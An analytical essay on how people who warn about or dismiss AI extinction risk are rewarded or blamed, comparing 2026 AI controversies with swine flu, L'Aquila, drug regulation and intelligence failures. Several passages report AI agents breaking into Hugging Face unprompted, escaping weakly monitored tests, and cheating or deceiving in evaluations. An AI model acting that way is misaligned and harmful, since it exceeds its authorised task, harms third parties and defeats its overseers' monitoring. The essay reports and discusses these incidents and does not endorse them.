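### What Coxon gave up

Coxon worked at OpenAI for about three years before he joined Anthropic in May. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Mills reports in *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

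He still owned shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called them "blood money" but explained why he was keeping them: "I like money, bro". People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

His loss of Anthropic shares is good evidence that he wasn't advertising the company, since someone who wanted to push up the share price would have waited until he owned some. He may still have wanted attention. In the payoff table, lost pay lowers the immediate reward for warning, A, and attention raises it, but outsiders can't tell which effect was larger. The baseline warning threshold rises from 57% to 86% if his lost pay outweighed the attention by 0.5, and falls to 29% if the attention outweighed the lost pay by the same amount.

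Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's posts reached 100 million people. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Julie Menin, the Speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of the big AI companies, while the council considered a package of safety bills. By November the intense media attention had been hard on him, according to The Standard, although he said he felt fine. He planned to work for a non-profit.

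In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that sides with him, supports this by reporting that the Wall Street Journal published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared, and that three people who work for advocacy groups shared the thread within 15 minutes. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, also sees an organised media strategy but thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

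The timing suggests that Jacob Coxon planned ahead, as anyone who gives a newspaper an exclusive must, but planning is not evidence either way of whether he believed what he wrote. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he had first taken his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic.

The newsletter's better point is that the press treated Coxon's warning more like a leak, although most of it was a forecast. He produced no memo and disclosed no hidden incident, and when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet."

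He did offer testimony on whether people in the industry say what they think, which outsiders can't easily observe. Many executives and senior researchers, he wrote, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. If he is right, people at the laboratories give lower estimates of the risk in public than they believe. But this is one man's account of private conversations, and Hubinger's reply confirmed only that he and colleagues had the fear, not that executives hide it.

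### Why Hubinger kept his job

Hubinger told the public that his employer's product might kill everyone and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). Saying this would get most employees fired. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the exchange the next morning. Two months later, Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, still described Hubinger as Anthropic's alignment lead.

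Anthropic's chief executive had already put the chance that things go very badly at 25%, so Hubinger was agreeing with his boss about the danger. Admitting that there was no plan was more daring, but he softened it by saying that the company was trying its best.

Hubinger and Coxon voiced much the same fear about the same company on the same day. Coxon lost his shares because he resigned, and nothing suggests that Anthropic would have dismissed him for his opinion. So his loss shows how strongly he felt, not that his employer punished him for the warning. Geoffrey Hinton's case is less clear. According to Prospect, he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, which implies that he expected some difficulty if he stayed.

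Warners like Hubinger may also suffer because many people don't believe they mean what they say. Wennerberg complains that Hubinger announced possible human extinction as if it were a fun fact. He complains that Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, did the opposite by putting his warning in a long, carefully qualified post. Shlegeris wrote in November that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally, through death, enslavement, war or similar damage.

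Wennerberg says he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed such numbers. When he asked at a book talk why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with people who fear extinction, the audience laughed. He finds members of Stop AI, a protest group, more convincing because they have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, but adds that people could accuse them of being mad. Warners therefore seem insincere if they stay calm and unstable if they panic. This harm to their reputation is real, although it is hard to compare with a lost job.

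The fear itself can also harm people. According to Forlini, the Financial Times reported that some staff at the leading AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun cited people's "mental issues" as a sign that the movement behind the warnings was toxic.

### Does predicting doom pay?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that people who warn of extinction are often responding to incentives. His letter in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* lists several:

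- A company that trains large models can persuade governments to burden its competitors with rules.
- An entrepreneur can impress investors, because a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- A legislator or a company can offer to save the public from everyone else's dangerous AI.
- A business that helps AI developers comply with new rules needs there to be new rules.
- Anyone can get attention cheaply.

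Ng has also seen people start with mild warnings, enjoy the praise, and become more alarmist. Once they have said something in public, they feel they have to stay consistent with it. He concedes that it is hard to guess any particular person's motives and says he would rather argue about policies.

LeCun told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* likewise blames executives' own warnings for the public's hostility. Investors' reactions are the most measurable test of LeCun's argument, and so far they are inconclusive. Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, but she suspects that the warnings suit the executives.

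Two months later, Anthropic made the largest initial share offering ever, so the warnings had evidently not frightened investors away. They may not have attracted any either. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading. OpenAI, where Coxon said many people had not absorbed the stakes, was valued at $1.25 trillion in a private funding round that month. Those two figures give little sign that a reputation for alarm adds much to a company's value, though the companies differ in many other ways.

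Individual researchers face different incentives from companies. Amuse on X lists grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended in 2025: over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and $516,000 for Encode AI. So a person can make a living by warning about AI. But someone in Coxon's position could have said nothing and collected shares in a trillion-dollar company, so money can't easily explain why Coxon gave a warning, though it might explain why a person without such a job would.

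Tallinn also led an early investment in Anthropic, and the newsletter treats this as a reason to doubt the groups he supports. His investment might benefit from rules that shut out small competitors, but it might suffer from the slowdown that many of these groups want.

Dismissers have financial interests too, so an interest in the outcome is a poor way to tell the two sides apart. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Ng discloses that he strongly favours the AI community and open-source software. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, had raised about $1 billion by March 2026.

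Lennard makes a different criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid questions about the harm AI already does, for example through data centres and weapons. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complains in Prospect that interviewers in the September coverage credulously treated industry insiders as experts, whether they were enthusiastic or terrified, and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect itself argues that enthusiasts and doomers differ less than they seem to, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is.

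If Bender is right, the press rewards people more for building AI than for fearing it. Its treatment of LeCun fits this claim. He dismisses the danger and still gets long interviews because he helped invent the technology.

### The charge of crying wolf

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their warnings because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. In March 2026, Marcus repeated the worry in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoting the writer Casey Mock's claim that doomers' predictions had been "nearly without exception, wrong".

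A warning is a false alarm only if it predicted a danger by some date and the danger didn't appear. People who accuse AI risk warners of raising false alarms seldom name such a prediction. A request on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since failed turned up none that clearly qualified, although most of the people who saw it probably sympathised with the warners.

Critics often point to old proposals for regulation instead. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, suggested strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, though companies had already released models trained with more. That threshold now looks far too low, but someone who asks for a precaution against an unlikely disaster has not predicted the disaster. Critics also often cite OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019, but the concern then was misinformation and similar misuse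 rather than extinction.

Most of the claims with dates have not come due, and only some of them concern extinction:

| Speaker | Claim | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than humans will arrive in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Marcus, summer 2025 | Timelines of two to three years for AGI "don't even pass the sniff test" | By mid-2028 |
| Marcus, summer 2025 | It is hard to find any domain where language models truly act autonomously | Already |
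| Hubinger, September 2026 | There is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | 2036, if anyone is alive |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that matches a laboratory's researchers will arrive in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | There is about a 20% chance that AI prevents normal life within a year | November 2027 |

People who forecast AI capabilities risk their reputations sooner than people who estimate the chance of extinction. If 2027 ends without an AI that can match a laboratory's researchers, people will quote the AI Futures Project's forecast against the project, and probably against Hubinger too, though he never made that forecast. Marcus expects something like this. He says he wants society to prepare for AGI, and he fears that nobody will listen to warnings when it arrives.

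Marcus's own side also has a forecast to defend: the sentence about autonomy, which he drafted in 2025 and published in March 2026. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He might reply that the agents were carrying out a task people had set, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Marcus's main charge in March was that people who proclaimed that AGI was near had wanted to slow AI down but accelerated it instead, which is a more serious charge than making a failed prediction. He thinks their predictions gave the AI companies free publicity that helped make them rich, and persuaded the White House that language models were critical to national survival.

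Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary. Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones that kill without human control. Hegseth rejected Amodei's conditions and got a contract from OpenAI, which Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype.

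This is plausible but far from proven. AI companies advertise their own products, and their executives had made grand promises without help from people who feared extinction. Marcus doesn't try to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the promises.

Survivors who agreed with Marcus might blame the warner for a disaster that proved her right, because they believed her warnings had helped to build the thing she warned about. G in the payoff table would then be small or even negative.

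### Blame for rules that don't exist yet

The third claim in the argument for asymmetric accountability was that warners take the blame for what precautions cost. California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, doesn't test this claim cleanly, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and developers never had to pay to comply. Ng's letter still accused one of the bill's prominent backers of a conflict of interest, so people evidently attack a precaution's supporters even before it has cost them anything.

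Sacks has done the same at the national level. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules to keep out competitors. In August 2026 he attacked a proposed regulator that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences, and said that China would win if the United States created it. He blamed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

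In September the attack widened to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time and counts AI among its priorities. Several senior administration figures turned on it within a week of Coxon's resignation (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism" (Gyauch-Lewis, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, 2026). In a memo, the White House accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families" (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Critics of the administration called all this a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026).

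The movement also has opponents on the left. Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it gave them an excuse to hoard wealth. So people who warn about extinction can't count on one political party for support when the other attacks them.

It isn't clear that the attacks have hurt. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP in November, "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York. He has an interest in saying so. But the same report describes the movement's worst recent damage as the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its best-known donor, which had nothing to do with AI. Hostility from a government may do a researcher little harm if her colleagues and funders share her views, and may even make them more loyal.

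### What happened to the dismissers after the Hugging Face breach

The fourth claim, that dismissers lose little, needs cases where somebody told people not to worry and something then went wrong. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow prizewinner, said the break-in should serve as a wake-up call, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. He noted that AI agents had been cheating and deceiving in controlled tests for months.

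LeCun, who in 2025 considered the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, has retracted nothing. On 1 October 2026, after the breach and several later incidents, he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them. He said the agents had done what people asked them to do, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called Amodei "crazy". The main professional consequence so far seems to be more coverage, since other outlets picked up the interview (e.g. Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

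Sacks had been more careful. In May 2025 he said that AI growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that people were hyping it "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The breach was at least some evidence, but in a post on 13 September he treated it as a product liability issue and suggested that the calls for a slowdown were either regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop" (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told an interviewer that month that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

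He left his job as the White House's AI czar in March, about four months before the breach, so the breach can't be the reason he left. He still co-chaired the president's science council in September. In December Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, praised him for seeing through Anthropic before everyone else. The summer's incidents seem to have improved his reputation, at least among his allies.

Marcus is harder to classify, because he tells people not to fear extinction by 2030 but has warned for years that reckless companies would cause trouble. On 29 September, he wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the incident was "exactly the nightmare" he had been predicting. He could reasonably take credit for that prediction, regardless of whether his remark about autonomy held up.

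None of the three lost a post over the breach, and none took anything back. One reason is that people had somebody more obvious to blame. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the incident the "responsibility of OpenAI management". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, also blamed the organisation that had designed the agents and failed to contain them. After a visible disaster, people usually blame the system's operator first, and a commentator who had called such systems harmless can join in the criticism.

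If a disaster proves a dismisser wrong but he loses nothing because people blame the company, the baseline warning threshold rises from 57% to 80%. But the breach killed nobody, and the survivors of a disaster that killed thousands might be less forgiving.

### Does the breach tell us anything about extinction?

LeCun can fairly stand by his view of extinction, because the people he disagrees with don't claim that present systems could cause it. Coxon told CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", and that the worst today's models could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger worries about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. A break-in by a much weaker system can't confirm or refute LeCun's forecast or Hubinger's.

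The incident can still shift the odds. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI would be dangerously hard to control. If the test environment was as leaky as LeCun says, an incident like this was fairly likely anyway, say 60% if the danger is real and 40% if it isn't. Her estimate should then rise only to 27%. If the environment had been well built, with chances of 30% and 5%, her estimate should rise to 60%.

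So the argument depends on how surprising the breach was. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, supports LeCun. He writes that three months of reporting showed OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and that frightened observers had accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products were.

Bad restrictions don't explain every breakout. The agents that broke out during OpenAI's September pause first had to find unknown software flaws, but OpenAI had told them to try, so those tests show the agents' abilities rather than their inclinations. At Hugging Face the agents attacked another company without being told to, but the barriers were weak. LeCun would find it much harder to explain an agent that broke through strong barriers without being told to.

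A dismisser can attribute almost any incident to poor engineering, and a warner can call almost any incident a "warning shot", as Coxon did with this one. Neither can lose the argument unless he says in advance which incident would change his mind. Dignum's position partly avoids this problem. She thinks the breach is evidence about whether companies test and contain their systems properly, and she wants the law to require them to do so, which would make sense whether or not extinction is a serious risk.

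### The warners nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample. We know about Coxon because his post spread around the world. Mills mentions other researchers, particularly at Google, who also resigned over safety, but few readers could name them. If a hundred people give up their jobs to warn the public and two become famous, a study of those two will make warning look far more rewarding than it usually is. The sample of dismissers is also skewed toward famous people, since newspapers interview LeCun rather than the hundreds of engineers who quietly agree with him.

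There is also no comparison group. To measure how much a warning harms the person who gives it, somebody would have to spend several years following researchers with similar jobs, some of whom had published high estimates, some low ones and some none.

Timing also affected how the warnings were received. Prospect notes that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, since Nick Bostrom had made the case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But the public was already uneasy in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. The same resignation two years earlier might have brought Coxon a few thousand views and no invitation to testify. Politicians had also become more receptive. Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, according to The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account of the warners' political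 connections.

The warners with the best record in this affair are anonymous. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that Marcus relays. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep the releases on schedule, and the employees said no extra security followed. The models then escaped during testing. The newspaper didn't name the employees because they had no permission to speak publicly, so they got no public credit for being right. Marcus wanted OpenAI's board to replace the management but assumed the board would do nothing.

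## Do other fields punish the false alarm or the missed danger?

The AI cases are too few and too recent to show which mistake is usually punished more. Public health, earthquake science, drug regulation and military intelligence have longer records, and in each of them people survived to judge both kinds of error. In some cases the people who raised a false alarm fared worse, but in others it was the people who missed a danger.

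### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. It spread to more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding area. David Sencer, the director of the US Center for Disease Control (CDC), had to decide whether to recommend vaccinating the whole country. He had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

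Sencer's advisory committee met on 10 March. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter in Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's 1978 history of the affair, reports that most members put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They kept these figures to themselves because they considered them personal judgements and not science. Sencer's memo of 13 March called a pandemic a "strong possibility". Two days later, according to the next chapter, *Cooper Endorses*, health secretary David Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

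Mathews later explained that he thought the government had to act because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had saved the money since the risk was only 2 or 5%. CDC staff had expected blame either way. If a pandemic came, people would be angry that they couldn't get their injections in time, and if it didn't, they would accuse the CDC of crying wolf. One staff member called it "a no-win situation". But a colleague from another agency warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, and Sencer argued in his memo that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

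So before the outcome was known, the officials expected a missed danger to hurt them more than a false alarm. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. The pandemic never came, but doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early estimates put the risk at about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, which would mean about 430 cases and 20 deaths among the 45 million. Officials halted the programme on 16 December.

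On 7 February 1977 Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, announced that he was replacing Sencer. Reporters had seen the two men talking during a televised meeting and assumed that Califano had just fired Sencer to distance himself from the programme. But according to *Califano Comes In*, a later chapter of the same history, Califano's undersecretary had told Sencer three days earlier that he would have to go. Califano's team thought that Sencer had run the CDC for too long, that swine flu had made him less effective, and that a change of government was a good time to replace him. Califano commissioned this history, so it may favour him, but it still includes swine flu among the reasons.

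Sencer's career survived, and he later became New York City's health commissioner, but the headline of his obituary was *Official known for '76 swine flu fiasco has died* (Stobbe, 2011).

The case supports the claim that people who warn of a danger are blamed for the harm precautions do, but it isn't a clean test, because the false alarm came with a vaccine that seemed to have injured people. If the vaccine had been harmless, the programme would have wasted only $137 million, or about 64 cents per American. (Newspapers wrongly put the cost at $1.9 billion.) Sencer and Millar think that if the virus had returned, the risk from the vaccine would have seemed trivial compared with the harm from the virus. Sencer had also designed and run the vaccination programme, whereas a researcher who publishes an estimate of AI risk usually leaves the precautions to others.

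### What the L'Aquila court blamed

In early 2009, small earthquakes kept shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On 31 March, a government commission on major risks met there to discuss the tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection agency, said they posed "no danger". On 6 April, a much larger earthquake killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014).

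In October 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. The prosecution's case was about what the experts had told the public, though many people took the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. According to The Local, the judge accepted that they had offered "disastrous reassurance" when they should have made clear that a serious earthquake was a real risk. Physics World reports that in his 943-page explanation, he blamed them for their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection.

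At the 2014 appeal, defence lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the experts' words and the deaths, according to Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter*. That November, three judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They called the reasoning behind the original convictions "uncertain and fallacious" and found no fault with the scientists' analysis of the risk, according to Cartlidge's *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (2015). The seismologist Giulio Selvaggi said he had shown the meeting a map with L'Aquila in the highest hazard category. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the judges cleared De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths in the case but not over the other 13. Italy's Supreme Court upheld both decisions a year later,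 according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

The appeal judges therefore separated the analysis of a risk from a public promise of safety. A scientist who gives a low probability and explains the hazard is in a much better legal position than an official who says there is no danger. If an AI disaster led to a similar trial, "don't worry" would probably be harder to defend than "0.1%", although it is harder to penalize with a scoring rule. But the scientists spent two years as convicted criminals before they were acquitted, which might persuade others to keep quiet instead of speaking more carefully.

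At L'Aquila, an alarm and a reassurance given within about a week of each other both got people into trouble. The alarm came from Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who believed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. In late March he warned of an earthquake in the nearby town of Sulmona. No large earthquake struck Sulmona, and the authorities reported him for spreading panic. His method has not convinced seismologists, so the later disaster did not prove him right.

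### Why drug regulators prefer delay

Drug regulators routinely have to choose between these errors. They can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, which is a missed danger, or hold back one that turns out to be safe, which is a false alarm.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 1,000 lives a year but kill 100 people through side effects. If a regulator approves it a year early, 900 more people survive overall, but the 100 who die have medical records that mention the drug and relatives who can hire lawyers. If the regulator delays it for a year, 1,000 people die of heart disease, and hardly any of their families will know that the drug could have saved them.

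In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained that he could not find one case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated it for failing to approve a drug. He said hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

Caution can even make a regulator famous. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Elsewhere, thousands of mothers who had taken it gave birth to children with severe deformities. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. She got credit for prevention because Americans could see the harm in countries that had approved the drug. A similar comparison with Italy, which was unprepared for Y2K, suggested that many Y2K repairs had prevented very little.

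The pressure on the FDA became more balanced when people harmed by delays organised. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Many of them were dying, and they could name the drugs they were waiting for. In 1992 the FDA set up a faster approval route for drugs against life-threatening illnesses, though drug companies and politicians had also been pushing for speed.

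Blame falls the opposite way in the argument about AI. In drug regulation, the harm from delay is diffuse, while dismissing a danger creates victims who complain. The law also requires a company to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, so a cautious regulator can prevent a sale just by remaining unconvinced. Somebody who warns about AI usually has to persuade others to stop something that is already legal.

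### Why intelligence analysts warn too much

Intelligence analysts have their own reasons to lean towards alarm. After a surprise attack, investigators can nearly always find a report that somebody should have taken more seriously, but they rarely review predicted attacks that never came.

Suppose an analyst faces equal reputational stakes, no attack would cause extinction, and preparations deter a quarter of real attacks. He would then warn if he thought the probability of an attack was above 44%. If a false alarm hurts his reputation only a fifth as much, that threshold falls to 12%. The general who has to mobilise an army on his advice bears most of the burden of false alarms.

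Richard Betts, a political scientist who has studied surprise attacks, explained in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) why this does not make a country safe. A more sensitive warning system catches more attacks but produces more false alarms, and leaders then take the next warning less seriously. Betts concluded that some intelligence failures are inevitable, however the agencies are organised.

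Israel made both errors within a few months in 1973. In the spring David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, prepared for an Egyptian attack although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira seemed to have been right and the money spent on preparations seemed wasted. In the autumn Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel called up most of its reserves only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Zeira's low estimate in the spring had helped his reputation, but a similar estimate in the autumn helped end his career. An official inquiry recommended removing both him and Elazar, despite Elazar's earlier caution.

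False alarms can have victims too. In 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a year after they had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September. Official inquiries criticised them for both failures. By then, the false alarm had helped to justify a war.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested how an ordinary audience reacts to ordinary mistakes, which famous cases can't show. They put people in charge of a town's roads in a computer game. Each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and could either spend $1,000 of game money on salt or save it and risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. The researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer advised salting.

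*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. After exclusions, the experiment had 354 participants, all from introductory psychology courses. Every version of the game had 18 freezing nights.

| Computer advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Warnings that were false alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1.00 = advice had no effect) |
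|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust was lowest when the computer gave the most false alarms. The gap between the top and bottom rows is a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Participants trusted the computer in the bottom row at least as much as any other, although it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. In their ratings, they seemed to mind false alarms more than missed dangers. But they stopped following that computer's advice, which suggests they had noticed the misses.

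Cutting the false-alarm rate slightly, from 64% to 60%, had no statistically significant effect on trust or compliance among participants who saw only the advice. But showing people the probability of freezing raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and led to better decisions.

This supports stating a probability when warning about AI, but the rest of the experiment applies poorly to a single forecast of extinction, because the students judged one computer over dozens of nights and soon learned whether each warning had been right. The closest comparison in AI would be a person who makes many short-term forecasts, such as which abilities the next model will have.

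False alarms may lead to deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) used a regression to compare US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. It found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the local false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression missed, and later research on how people respond to tornado warnings has had mixed results.

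If the effect is real, a false alarm harms the people who ignore the next warning. Simmons and Sutter did not measure what happened to the forecasters, so their result doesn't show whether forecasters are punished for false alarms. It does suggest that false alarms about AI would harm society.

### What happens when an "unlikely" disaster occurs?

Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark tested the opposite mistake in *When unlikely outcomes occur*. In the first experiment, 291 people read that a volcanologist considered it "unlikely" that lava would flow 3.5 km, or gave it a 20% chance, or used both expressions. The lava then flowed further than that. Participants rated the volcanologist's expertise and trustworthiness on five-point scales before and after learning the outcome.

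The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" and least with "20%". The choice of expression explained about 8% of the variation in how much credibility was lost. In a second experiment, which involved 243 people and was about a flood or forest fire, it explained about 9%. A third experiment, with 246 people, found no reliable difference between "20%", "15–25%" and "10–30%". Among the third experiment's less numerate participants, average credibility fell by 1.07 points after the fire and 0.62 after the flood.

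This is closer to AI risk than the road-salting game, because participants judged one forecast of one disaster. It suggests that D, the dismisser's loss after a visible disaster, is greater than zero even for someone who gave a reasonable probability. But the participants only read a story in which nobody had lost a relative, and they had nothing to lose from precautions. In the first experiment, many participants gave reasons such as "better to be safe than sorry" when asked whether to evacuate a city.

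Expressing an estimate as a number seems to protect credibility less when the estimate is high. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), an earlier study by the same researchers, also covered "likely" events that failed to happen, which are closer to false alarms. Numbers preserved credibility better than words only when the forecast probability was low. Collins and Mandel found the same pattern with stock tips, but in their experiment the adviser's accuracy mattered far more than the choice between numbers and words. Accurate forecasts received an average credibility score of 6.97, compared with 3.92 for inaccurate ones.

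They also mention a consequence for intelligence agencies, which have tended to assume that vague words protect them from blame. If an agency calls an attack "unlikely" and the attack happens, the agency might have been better protected if it had given a numerical probability.

None of these experiments compared a false alarm with a missed danger while keeping the stakes and the forecaster the same. They show that either mistake can reduce trust, but not which one reduces it more.

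### What decides the direction of blame?

People tend to punish the mistake whose victims they can identify. The L'Aquila case concerned 29 particular deaths, and people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome could attribute it to an injection. That helps explain why Sencer was punished for a false alarm and De Bernardinis for a missed danger. People who die waiting for a drug usually can't identify what harmed them, which is why the AIDS protesters were so unusual.

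Whether an organised group pays for precautions seems to matter less than the argument about AI assumes. American taxpayers shared the cost of the swine flu programme, but Sencer still lost his job. Drug companies are well organised and lose a great deal of money when approvals are delayed, yet regulators have often preferred to delay. Companies may hold back from complaining because they need the same agency to approve their next drug.

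Almost everyone punished in these cases had a formal duty to protect the public. Such a duty makes silence riskier, because an official who says nothing has failed to do his job. A hairdresser in L'Aquila who told her customers not to worry would not have risked prosecution. But Sencer had this duty and was still punished when his warning proved wrong, and too few people in these cases lacked such a duty for us to tell how much it matters.

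People tend to notice a needless precaution sooner than a missed danger, because the precaution costs money at once, while someone who dismisses a danger looks sensible until something goes wrong. De Bernardinis looked sensible for six days before the earthquake, and Zeira was praised about five months before he was proved wrong. A person who dismisses AI risk might look sensible for decades, and could retire before anything goes wrong.

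These patterns come from a handful of well-known cases, which probably overstate the usual penalties for both mistakes.

### Applying the conditions to AI

The conditions are different for each kind of speaker on AI:

| Speaker | Can victims trace harm to the speaker? | Who pays for the precautions? | Formal duty to warn? | Which mistake shows first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, if he approved the system | AI companies and their customers | Usually | A needless delay |
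| Academic | Rarely | Nobody, unless officials act on her advice | Only if she advises them officially | Often neither during her career |
| Laboratory head | Yes, through the company | His own investors, staff and customers | Partly, through law and company policy | Either, within months |
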